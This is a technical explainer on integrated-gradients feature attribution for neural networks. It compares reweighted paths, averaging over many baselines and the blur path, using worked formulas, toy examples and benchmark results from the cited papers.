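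Where the output is flat, the weight is zero, so the gradients there don't contribute to the attributions. Walker and colleagues propose as an axiom that a point on the path should contribute only if the output is changing there. By this axiom, IG's scores of 3.5 and −2.5 for the first function above are wrong, although they match the effect of removing the features.

Walker and colleagues also claim completeness, provided that the output never decreases along the path. Their proof changes the variable of integration from $\alpha$ to the output itself and concludes that the method is a path method. But it leaves out the matching change in the speed of the features, which would cancel the weight and give back ordinary IG. Adding up the formula over the features shows the problem directly:

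$$\sum_i \mathrm{IDG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \left(\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\right)^2 d\alpha .$$

If the output rises steadily from 0 to 2, the attributions add up to 4. If it rises by 1 within a tenth of the path and is flat elsewhere, they add up to 10. Doubling the network's output quadruples every score, so linearity fails too. Where the output falls along part of the path, the weight is negative, so a feature that is lowering the output there gets a positive attribution. These problems don't necessarily spoil the ranking of pixels within one image, but the size of a score no longer measures a share of the output.

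The experiments test how well each method ranks pixels. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels, highest-ranked first. The score is the average class probability along the way, so higher is better. The deletion test blackens pixels in the same order, so lower is better. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs with the network ResNet101, IG scored 0.498 for insertion and 0.181 for deletion, Split IG 0.535 and 0.148, and Integrated Decision Gradients 0.592 and 0.108. Integrated Decision Gradients also came first on the paper's other tests and on two more networks.

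A large part of this lead comes from where the method takes its samples. If the output rises within a fifth of the path, only about ten of 50 evenly spaced points fall in the rise. Walker and colleagues record the output along the path, then place more points where it grows fastest. In one example, 31 of the 50 points fall in the first fifth, and the resulting map is as good as one from 600 evenly spaced points.

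Without this sampling, using evenly spaced points, the weighting alone improved on IG by 0.033 for insertion and 0.032 for deletion. Split IG's improvements in the main comparison were 0.037 and 0.033. The comparison is rough because the IG scores differ slightly between the two experiments, but it suggests that the continuous weight does about as well as a simple cut at 90%.

### Dividing each step's change among the features

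Another way to remove the influence of flat stretches is to divide the change in output at each step among the features, so that steps where the output doesn't change add nothing to the attributions.

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, short for Important Direction Gradient Integration, justify such a rule geometrically. Any small step along the path has a component in the direction of the gradient and a component at right angles to it. The component at right angles leaves the output unchanged to a first approximation, so Yang and colleagues call it the noise direction and drop it. They replace the actual step with a step along the gradient that is long enough to produce the same change in output. If $g_i$ is the partial derivative for feature $i$ at point $x_j$ of the path, that step adds

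$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_k g_k^2}\,\big(F(x_{j+1}) - F(x_j)\big)$$

to the attribution of feature $i$. Each feature receives a share of the change in proportion to its squared partial derivative. The shares add up to 1, so IDGI satisfies completeness exactly. It can use the points of any path, including those of Guided IG and Blur IG.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule gives up linearity, but it also restricts the sign of the attributions. Squares are never negative, so every feature that matters gets a positive share whenever the output rises. If the output only rises along the path, no feature can count against the prediction.

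The formula also lacks the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a feature can receive credit without changing. For $F = x_1 + x_2$ with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 1), IDGI gives each feature 0.5, even though only $x_1$ changes and it causes the whole rise from 1 to 2. IDGI splits the credit equally because it follows the gradient, which is equal in both features, instead of the step from baseline to input. The part of that step it discards as noise contains the information that $x_2$ stayed the same. In any linear model, IDGI divides credit using only the weights, in the same proportions for every input.

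IDGI nevertheless does well on image benchmarks. Yang and colleagues added it to IG, Guided IG and Blur IG and tested them on 11 ImageNet classifiers, using the 33,000 to 39,000 photographs that each classifier labelled correctly. IDGI improved all three methods on every classifier and every measure. For InceptionV3, the insertion score rose from 0.348 to 0.478 for IG, from 0.368 to 0.460 for Guided IG and from 0.305 to 0.446 for Blur IG.

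*Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) repeated the experiment on ten of the networks and mostly confirmed IDGI's improvements. The exceptions were small. On ResNet50V2, for example, IDGI lowered Blur IG's insertion score from 0.241 to 0.237. Scores are only safe to compare within one paper, because they differed much more between the two papers. Plain IG on InceptionV3 scored 0.135 in the repetition and 0.348 in the original. The repetition used 128 steps instead of 200, but that can't explain the gap, because IG's scores barely changed with the number of steps.

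IDGI's scores depend heavily on the number of steps. On DenseNet169, going from 32 to 128 steps raised the insertion score from 0.268 to 0.388 with IDGI, but only from 0.125 to 0.130 without it. Singhi and Kumari trace this to the replacement step, which reaches the right output only if the function is nearly linear over the distance. The usual check, that attributions add up to the change in output, can't reveal that the steps are too coarse, because IDGI's attributions satisfy it at any number of steps.

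Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the idea of dividing each step's change but soften the shares. They look for the most even division that still gives enough weight to features with large squared partial derivatives. The solution is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(g_k^2/\tau)} ,$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how even the division is. A low temperature gives nearly everything to the features with the largest gradients, and a high one gives every feature almost the same share. Myana and colleagues use $\tau = 3$ for most networks. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the weights stayed nearly even over the flat stretches and became as concentrated as IDGI's where the output rose. Small ups and downs on a flat stretch therefore spread thinly over the whole image instead of landing on a few pixels.

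The shares again add up to 1 at every step, so completeness holds. But the exponential of zero is 1, so even a feature with no effect gets a share. If $F = x_1$, the network ignores $x_2$, yet a temperature of 3 gives $x_2$ about 42% of the credit. This breaks the dummy axiom, which IG, IDGI and all ordinary path methods satisfy.

Myana and colleagues compared the method with IG, IDGI, Blur IG, Guided IG and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. On tests that depend only on the ranking of pixels, it roughly matched the best competitor, leading by 0.44% on average. It did much better at localisation, measured by the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the labelled object. On ResNet101 the overlap was 0.162, against 0.078 for IG and 0.021 for IDGI.

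IDGI did worse than IG on this measure for all six networks, although Yang and colleagues had reported large gains in localisation. To select the highlighted pixels, Yang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each image, whereas Myana and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the results over fixed thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. Squaring the gradients leaves a few pixels with very high scores and the rest near zero, so few of IDGI's pixels pass even the lowest threshold. Part of the new method's advantage probably comes from its more even scores.

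The largest reported gains are in stability under small changes to the input, averaging about 55 times better than the next-best method. Two of the three stability measures use the absolute size of the change in the attributions. A method that spreads one unit of credit over all the pixels gives each a tiny score, so the changes are tiny too. On ResNet101, the new method beats IDGI by a factor of about 116 on one of the absolute measures. On the relative measure, it beats the next-best method by a factor of about 12. That is still substantial, but a map that gave every pixel the same share would also be very stable. In the paper's own tests, the stability gains persisted at high temperatures while the ranking and localisation scores fell.

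### Weights that favour the input end

So far, all the weights have favoured the part of the path where the output changes. Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, leave the choice to the user:

$$\mathrm{PWIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $g$ is any non-negative function of the position on the path. The attributions add up to the average slope of the output weighted by $g$, so completeness fails in general unless $g$ is 1 everywhere. Linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom still hold, because the weights depend only on the position and not on the model.

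In their experiment, Kamalov and colleagues chose $g(\alpha) = e^{\alpha}$, which rises from 1 at the baseline to 2.72 at the input. On the networks that Miglani and colleagues studied, this would give extra weight to the flat part of the path. There is little evidence that this weighting helps. Kamalov and colleagues show attribution maps for a network that classifies brain scans into four stages of dementia, and judge that the highlighted regions agree with clinical markers, but they don't compare the maps with those from ordinary IG. They also clipped the scores at the 60th and 95th percentiles, which would clean up the maps under any weighting.

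*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* gets a similar weighting by changing the baseline. It draws many baselines from the straight line between the original baseline and the input, then averages their IG attributions. The paper proves that this is equivalent to path-weighted IG, with $g(\alpha)$ equal to the probability that a randomly drawn baseline lies before $\alpha$.

A run of IG that starts at position $s$ collects gradients only from $s$ to the input, so the gradient at $\alpha$ counts in exactly those runs that start before $\alpha$. If the baselines are spread uniformly over the line, the weight is $g(\alpha) = \alpha$. One weighted pass along the path then replaces the random sampling. This pass takes as much computation as ordinary IG, and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ for $m$ steps instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$.

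In the modified form of completeness, the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the sampled baselines. If the output has already levelled off at most of these baselines, that difference is small. The weights are also lowest near the original baseline, where the output usually rises, and highest at the input, which is the opposite of Split IG's weighting. Each run that starts on the flat stretch contributes only the kind of attributions that Miglani and colleagues found less faithful and more sensitive to noise.

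The paper argues that the method reduces noise. It models the gradient as a smooth signal plus independent noise at every point, and shows that uniform sampling cuts the variance of the attributions to a third. Simulations with three small functions match this result. But the weights average one half, so they also shrink the signal. For the linear test function, whose gradient is constant, the attribution falls to 50% of its IG value while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the signal. The paper tests no trained network, so it offers no evidence that real gradients near the input are more informative than those near the baseline.

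### The same function under every weighting

The table applies these methods to the first function above, where removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $x_2$ raises it by 3. The output rises by 1 from baseline to input.

| Method | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum | Completeness in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1 | yes |
| Split IG, cut at $\alpha = 0.25$ | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 | up to the chosen share |
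| Integrated Decision Gradients | 5 | −1 | 4 | no |
| IDGI | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1 | yes |
| Entropy-regularized IG, $\tau = 3$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | yes |
| Path-weighted IG, $g = e^{\alpha}$ | 5.72 | −4.59 | 1.14 | no |
| Path-sampled IG, uniform | 1.56 | −1.44 | 0.125 | modified |

IDGI and entropy-regularized IG satisfy completeness, but their scores don't show the strong negative effect of $x_2$ at all. Path-sampled IG shows the conflict between the features clearly, although its scores add up to only an eighth of the change in output. For a doctor who wants to know whether a finding counts against a diagnosis, the negative score may be the most useful part of the explanation, and a low-noise map without it would be misleading.

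Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path before relying on the attributions. If the plot shows a long flat stretch with large gradients, they recommend comparing IG with Split IG. When the two maps disagree about a feature, the analyst can change that feature in the input and check how the output changes. In the two-feature examples, this separates the real effect from the artefact with two extra runs of the model. This test is harder on images because single pixels rarely matter and the result depends on what replaces the removed pixels.

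## What changes when attributions are averaged over many baselines?

Reweighting the points on the path doesn't settle which baseline the path should start from. Expected gradients (EG) runs IG from many baselines and averages the results. IG gives black pixels no attribution when the baseline is black. If the baselines are photographs, a black pixel that gets no attribution with one will usually get some with another, because two photographs are rarely black in the same places.

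Erion and colleagues define the method for baselines that follow a distribution $D$ with density $p_D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int \left( (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \right) p_D(x')\,dx' .$$

The inner integral is ordinary IG from one baseline, and the outer one averages over the baselines. For $D$ they use the training data, with every example equally likely. Computed literally, 200 baselines with 200 steps each would take 40,000 gradients for a single explanation. But the inner integral is itself an average, over positions $\alpha$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two integrals merge into one expectation:

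$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Random sampling can estimate this directly:

1. Draw a training example $x'$ and a position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, and multiply each partial derivative by $x_i - x'_i$.
3. Repeat this $k$ times with new draws and average the results.

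Each draw takes one gradient, so 200 draws use up to 200 different baselines with the same number of gradients as one IG run with 200 steps. However, the scores contain random noise that shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, $k$, so halving the noise takes four times as many draws. Erion and colleagues explained 1,000 synthetic examples with different numbers of draws and found that the scores stabilized at 100 to 200 draws. On photographs, Sturmfels and colleagues observe in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that the method converges more slowly than IG for the same number of gradients.

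### Why one draw was enough during training

Erion and colleagues needed an estimate that took little computation because they wanted to use attributions to train networks. They add a penalty on the attributions to the usual training loss. For images, the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, so the network learns to rely on smooth regions instead of scattered pixels. With IG, every training step would need tens or hundreds of extra gradients, and they cite earlier work in which training took up to 30 times as long. They instead used expected gradients with $k = 1$ on images, which adds one gradient per step. The baselines are other images from the same batch, so training requires no extra data loading.

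A single draw gives a poor attribution map for any one image. Training still works with such estimates, as it does with losses estimated from small batches, because each step changes the network only slightly and the errors of many steps largely cancel. One pass through the training set uses every image as a baseline and includes tens of thousands of draws.

However, the cancellation is incomplete because the penalty contains absolute values. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have equal attributions on average, but differ by +1 or −1 in any single draw. The average difference is 0, but the penalty is 1 in every draw. Training with $k = 1$ therefore penalizes roughness in each draw, which is stricter than requiring a smooth average map.

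It still had the intended effect. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the penalized network had more than twice the accuracy of the ordinary one when the test images contained heavy noise, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. When Erion and colleagues limited this loss to one percentage point, the gain in robustness was modest, and penalizing plain gradients did about as well. They used more draws for other data, with 10 for predicting drug response from gene activity and 100 for predicting patients' survival, where the training set had only 100 patients. One draw isn't enough to explain a single prediction of a finished network, because there are no later training steps to cancel the sampling noise.

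### What the scores add up to

Every IG run in the average satisfies completeness for its own baseline. The averaged attributions therefore add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big].$$

If a network gives a scan a tumour probability of 0.98 and the network's average output over the training scans is 0.10, the attributions add up to 0.88. They explain why this scan scores higher than average.

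The product $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) shows how the average works. The baselines are the four corners of the unit square, each with probability 1/4.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | IG of $x_1$ | IG of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

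The sum is 0.75, or 1 − 0.25, because the fourth baseline is identical to the input and contributes nothing.

Plain IG from the average of the four corners, (0.5, 0.5), also gives each feature a score of 0.375. The two methods agree here because the features vary independently across the corners. If the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the average point is unchanged, so plain IG from it still gives 0.375 each. Expected gradients now gives 0.25 each, because the average output over the baselines has risen to 0.5. Averaging attributions over many baselines therefore reflects how features occur together, information that is lost when the baselines are averaged into a single point.

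### The blind spot moves to the average

In a linear model, $F(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, IG gives feature $i$ a score of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and averaging over the baselines gives

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = w_i\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i]\big).$$

This is exactly IG with the mean of the data as the baseline. A feature at its average value gets a score of zero, however large its weight. In a linear model, the method therefore replaces black with each pixel's average brightness as the value forced to be unimportant, although Erion and colleagues present it as a way to avoid forcing any particular pixel value to be unimportant. Many tabular datasets are rescaled so that every feature has a mean of zero, and for a linear model on such data, the method is the same as IG with a zero baseline.

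The advantage of expected gradients is clearer with a curved function. In the earlier risk model, blood sugar adds 1 to the risk at a level of 0, nothing at a healthy 90 and 0.5 at a diabetic 250. If half the patients in the data have a level of 90 and half have 250, blood sugar adds 0.25 on average. Expected gradients therefore gives a healthy patient −0.25, a diabetic +0.25 and a patient at 0 +0.75. IG from the mean would compare them all with a blood sugar of 170, which no patient in the data has. With expected gradients, a score of zero means that the patient's blood sugar raises the risk by the average amount. That is easier to interpret than a zero that means the patient's level matches an arbitrary baseline, although a strong effect that most patients share will still get a score near zero.

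### A consistent but small gain

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG, plain gradients and a random ranking on synthetic data with 60 features, some in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99. The label was a linear function of the features. They trained a network on 900 examples and tested the attributions on 100.

The benchmark has 18 metrics. Each one keeps or removes features in order of their attribution scores (positive, negative or absolute) and replaces the missing features with their means, values resampled from the data or imputed values. For example, one metric replaces features with their means, starting with those that supposedly raise the output least, and measures the area under the resulting output curve. Higher values are better on every metric.

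| Metric | EG | IG | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive, mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Keep absolute, imputed | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove positive, imputed | 3.525 | 3.365 | −0.020 | −0.106 |
| Remove absolute, imputed | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

Expected gradients beat IG on 17 of the 18 metrics and lost by 0.001 on the other, in the second row. If each metric were an independent fair coin toss, 17 or more wins would have a probability of $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is the p-value the paper reports. This overstates the evidence because the metrics are far from independent. All 18 score the same attributions of the same network on the same 100 examples, so a method that ranks slightly better would come out ahead on most of them at once.

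The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the gain, which is typically about 2% and at most 7%. On the first metric, moving from gradients to IG improves the score by 3.57 points, and moving from IG to expected gradients adds another 0.06. On a second dataset, with independent features, expected gradients won on 16 metrics and tied to three decimal places on two, again with small margins.

Large differences were unlikely on these data because the features have a mean of zero, so a zero baseline is also the average baseline. If a network had learned the linear rule exactly, IG from zero and expected gradients would have agreed up to sampling error. The benchmark therefore hardly tests the case that motivated the method, where the usual baseline is a poor choice.

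### Gaussian baselines and SmoothGrad

Baselines can also be drawn from distributions other than the training data. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) averages IG over several random-noise images and reports less noisy maps, though with "much room for improvement". *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) treats averaging over baselines as a general remedy for many attribution methods and names Gaussian noise around the input as a common choice of distribution.

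With that choice, expected gradients starts to look like SmoothGrad. Sturmfels and colleagues derive the connection. If the baseline is $x' = x + \varepsilon$, with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, then $x - x' = -\varepsilon$ and the point at position $\alpha$ on the path is $x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon$. The two methods then compute

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad \mathrm{SG}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

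where the second formula is the variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the input. (The article leaves out the minus sign in the first.) Both average gradients over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad always adds the full noise, while expected gradients adds a random fraction of it, and SmoothGrad multiplies by the noisy pixel instead of by the noise alone.

When the baselines are noisy copies of the input, expected gradients gives every feature of a linear model a score of zero, whereas SmoothGrad gives $w_i x_i$. This follows from the previous result, since the mean of these baselines is the input itself. Completeness still holds, because the noisy copies have the same average output as the original, so the scores should sum to zero. In a nonlinear model, the expected scores depend on how the slope changes around the input and no longer on the slope itself. With a finite sample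 of, say, 500 draws, the noise doesn't cancel completely, and what remains is largest where the weights are large, so a map of absolute values can look sensible even when the true scores are all zero.

Sturmfels and colleagues suggest why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can rely on one of them and ignore the rest. Independent noise on every pixel breaks this correlation, and the network has to use the whole group. They don't test this explanation.

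### Choosing a distribution

Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether replacing a single baseline with a distribution of baselines has "simply postponed the problem". They argue that the training data are a less arbitrary choice than any colour, because supervised learning already assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. The same assumption can describe the values an unknown pixel might have.

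The training data can still be the wrong comparison. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) works with a network that separates rare signal events from background events in particle collisions. It draws the baselines only from the background, since the physicists want to know what makes an event look like signal. Averaging over the whole training set would also include signal events, in whatever proportion the simulation produced them. The paper weights the background processes either equally or by how often they occur at the Large Hadron Collider. Equal weights compare the event with backgrounds in general, while weighting by frequency compares it with the background that the detector actually records.

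Averaging over baselines also requires choosing how far they should lie from the input. *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions* (Payne, Patrick and Fernandez) treats expected gradients as an average of gradients over a region of input space, which it restricts to a ball around the input. Radii of 1, 500 and 2,000 produce noticeably different maps for the same photograph. The paper's version also drops the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so the scores are average slopes and no longer add up to a change in output. The maps don't show which radius is right, because each one describes the network's behaviour in a different region.

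### Lines through superimposed pictures

A training photograph is a realistic baseline, but most points on the path from it to the input are not realistic images. Halfway between a truck baseline and a goldfinch input, the image shows a faint truck and a faint bird superimposed. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that such images lie outside the training distribution. With a black baseline, the halfway image is a darker goldfinch, which is arguably closer to the training data.

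Sarpong and Commey point out that with a zero baseline, the early part of the path can lie outside the data, where the gradients reflect extrapolation by the network. Real baselines fix the start of the path but leave the middle unrealistic. Averaging dilutes artefacts specific to one pair of images, such as those caused by a wheel that happens to lie across the bird's wing. It doesn't help if the network responds systematically to blended images, since that response is present in nearly every draw.

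*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) reports that expected gradients also often overestimates the importance of the background. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ probably explains this. An unrelated photograph used as a baseline differs from the input almost everywhere, so almost every background pixel can get a nonzero score, whereas a black baseline gives black background pixels a score of zero.

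### Baselines from the input's own neighbourhood

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues draw baselines from examples that the network treats similarly to the input. Their theoretical argument starts from a property called weak dependence. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, and weak dependence requires that an attribution depend on the input only through the region that contains it. Their example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. From a zero baseline, IG gives scores of (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). Both inputs lie in the upper region, where $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$, yet IG ranks $x_2$ first at (1.5, 1.5).

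A baseline in the same region removes the influence of the other formula, but it doesn't guarantee the ratio of 3 to 1. From the baseline (2, 3) to the input (4, 4), IG gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ and $1 \times 1 = 1$. The paper's proof omits the factor $x - x'$, but this factor makes the scores depend on the input again. The result from the zero baseline isn't clearly wrong either, because it attributes the output's rise from its value at zero, and $x_2$ did contribute more to that rise for the input (1.5, 1.5).

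In practice, the method finds neighbours by their outputs:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the raw class scores.
2. Group the images into clusters with similar scores, nine for the network VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34.
3. Divide each cluster into smaller ones, and keep the image nearest the centre of each as a representative, with a weight for the size of its group.
4. To explain an input, find its cluster and use the representatives as baselines, with one random position on each path.

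With nine clusters for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each cluster covers more than a hundred classes on average. That is far too broad to represent a single linear region, so the theory can't account for the results. The clusters do provide baselines that look more like the input to the network.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues tested the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and limited every path method to 20 gradients. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

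| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradients | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |

Expected gradients beats IG in all four columns, by a wider margin than on the synthetic data. Local path integration does better still on insertion but barely better on deletion. Strangely, in the last column IG does worse than a random order and plain gradients beat every path method, although the paper describes its own method as consistently better than the rest.

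With only five draws, local path integration also beat expected gradients with 20 on a score that combines the two tests. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues note that expected gradients improves with more draws, and attribute this to a better chance of including neighbours. A simpler explanation is that more draws make the average less noisy. Twenty draws is well below the 100 to 200 that Erion and colleagues needed, and baselines that resemble one another should give less variable estimates. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether local path integration did better because of its choice of baselines or because its average was less noisy.

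Using baselines similar to the input also changes what the scores explain. If a goldfinch image's cluster consists mostly of birds, the features that all birds share get little credit, and the scores show which features led the network to classify the image as a goldfinch rather than another bird. Explaining why it classified the image as a bird at all requires baselines less similar to the input.

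### Giving better baselines more weight

In *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that expected gradients weights every sampled baseline equally, even though some produce worse explanations than others. They compute IG from each baseline and mask the highest-scoring features until the output falls to a set percentage of its original value. If this takes $D_k$ features for baseline $k$, that baseline's weight is proportional to $1/D_k$. A baseline that needs 10 masked features gets four times the weight of one that needs 40. They report improvements of 10% to 35% over expected gradients on their main metrics.

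Tran and colleagues mask a feature by setting it to zero or to some neutral value, so their method again needs a baseline, which is the problem averaging was meant to solve. If the value is black, masking the black skin of the killer whale changes nothing. A map that correctly marks the skin would then need more masked pixels to lower the output, so its baseline would get less weight. Baselines also get more weight if they do well on a removal test, so if the evaluation also removes features, part of the improvement comes from choosing the weights with a similar test.

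Linearity also fails because the weights depend on the model. The search for $D_k$ saves time by assuming that the output only falls as more features are removed, which may not hold for real networks. The method also needs a full IG map from each baseline before it can weight that baseline, so it loses the computation saved by using one gradient per baseline. Tran and colleagues recover some of that saving by discarding the weakest baselines.

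### Baselines with neutral predictions

Researchers can also judge a baseline by the network's output for it. In an early example from chemistry, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) uses a baseline molecule whose features are all zero. The network's output for this empty molecule wasn't neutral, so the researchers added copies of it to the training data until it scored 0.5, midway between the typical scores of the two classes. The attributions of a confidently classified molecule then add up to about +0.5 or −0.5. But this changed the network they were trying to explain, and the score of 0.5 shows only that the network learned the extra examples.

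Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, keeps the model fixed and changes the distribution of baselines. The paper concerns Shapley values, for which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) had already defined a version with random baselines. Hentschel criticizes the habit of choosing reference data for convenience and argues that the question being asked should determine the choice. To explain why a model gives a particular output instead of its unconditional prediction, which is roughly its average output, Hentschel proposes using real observations from a limited part of the data rather than the full sample.

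Keeping only baselines whose predictions are close to the average would make every comparison explain roughly the difference from the average prediction. Suppose a model gives 90% of patients a risk of 0.02 and the other 10% a risk of 0.82, for an average of 0.10. For a patient with a risk of 0.50, expected gradients explains a rise of 0.48 from the low-risk group in nine-tenths of the draws and a fall of 0.32 from the high-risk group in the rest. The average change is a rise of 0.40, but each feature's score combines reasons the patient's risk is higher than one group's with reasons it is lower than the other's. If all the baselines had a risk of 0.10, every comparison would explain the same rise of 0.40.

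This approach is hard to apply in the example because no patient has a risk near 0.10. The more confident a classifier is, the fewer real examples lie near its average output, and those few may be unusual. The analyst must then accept baselines with less neutral predictions or construct artificial ones, which may again be unlike anything in the training data.

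## What does blurring the input instead of dimming it change?

Blur IG starts its path from a fully blurred copy of the input rather than from other images. With a black baseline, IG gradually brightens a photograph, so large shapes and fine detail appear at the same rate. Blur IG gradually sharpens the blurred copy, so large shapes appear first and fine detail last. Xu and colleagues designed it for images and sound, where a single pixel or moment means little and the information is in edges, textures and frequencies.

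### The blur path and its equation

In the weighted average that a Gaussian blur computes for each pixel, nearer pixels count more. Let $x(u,v)$ be the brightness of the input at column $u$ and row $v$. The blurred image is

$$L(u,v,\alpha) = \sum_{m}\sum_{n}\frac{1}{\pi\alpha}\,e^{-(m^2+n^2)/\alpha}\;x(u-m,\,v-n),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the width of the blur and $\alpha = 0$ stands for the sharp image. A more familiar measure of width is the standard deviation $\sigma$, in pixels, with $\sigma^2 = \alpha/2$. Putting this path into the general formula for path methods gives

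$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(u,v) = \int_{\infty}^{0}\frac{\partial F(L)}{\partial L(u,v)}\,\frac{\partial L(u,v,\alpha)}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The second factor is the speed at which the blur changes the pixel. Software replaces infinity with a maximum $\alpha_{\max}$ and takes $s$ steps:

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(u,v) \approx -\frac{\alpha_{\max}}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{\partial F(L)}{\partial L(u,v)}\,\frac{\partial L(u,v,\alpha_i)}{\partial\alpha},\qquad \alpha_i = \frac{i\,\alpha_{\max}}{s}.$$

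The minus sign is there because the path runs from large $\alpha$ to small. (The published sum omits it, and the published blur formula has the pixel's position in the exponent where the offsets $m$ and $n$ belong. Both look like misprints.)

Blur integrated gradients is a path method, so its scores add up to the output on the sharp image minus the output on the most blurred one. It does not satisfy the symmetry axiom, because two interchangeable pixels of equal brightness can have different neighbours and so change at different points along the path. Xu and colleagues argue that symmetry ignores where features are, which makes sense only for inputs without a geometry, such as text.

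The blurred images obey the diffusion equation,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha} = \frac14\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial u^2}+\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial v^2}\right),$$

which also describes how heat spreads through a metal plate. The expression in brackets, the Laplacian, is positive where a pixel is darker than its surroundings and negative where it is brighter. A pixel that matches its surroundings stays still for the moment, and its gradient adds nothing to its score. Inside an evenly coloured area, a pixel starts to change only when the blur is wide enough to bring in colour from beyond the edge.

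### Attributions by scale

The same equation tells us how fast each pattern fades. Stripes that repeat every $\lambda$ pixels keep a share $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$ of their contrast.

| Blur $\sigma$, in pixels | Stripes repeating every 8 pixels | Stripes repeating every 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 99% |
| 3 | 6% | 89% |
| 6 | 0% | 64% |
| 20 | 0% | 1% |

As the blur decreases, the wide stripes regain nearly all their contrast by $\sigma = 3$, while the narrow ones appear almost entirely between $\sigma = 3$ and $\sigma = 0$. Each stretch of the path therefore mostly restores detail of one size, and an analyst can draw a separate map for each stretch. Dimming doesn't separate detail by size, because at half brightness both sets of stripes keep half their contrast.

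Xu and colleagues used this to find the scale at which a network recognises an object. For a photograph of a jackfruit, the coarse part of the path highlighted the stem and overall shape, and the fine part highlighted the spiky skin. Most of the attribution accumulated between $\sigma = 6$ and $\sigma = 3$ for a steel arch bridge, and between $\sigma = 3$ and $\sigma = 0$ for a Maltese dog, probably because telling dog breeds apart takes fine detail. Dogs and bridges appear at similar sizes in the photographs, so the dogs' smaller real size doesn't by itself explain the difference.

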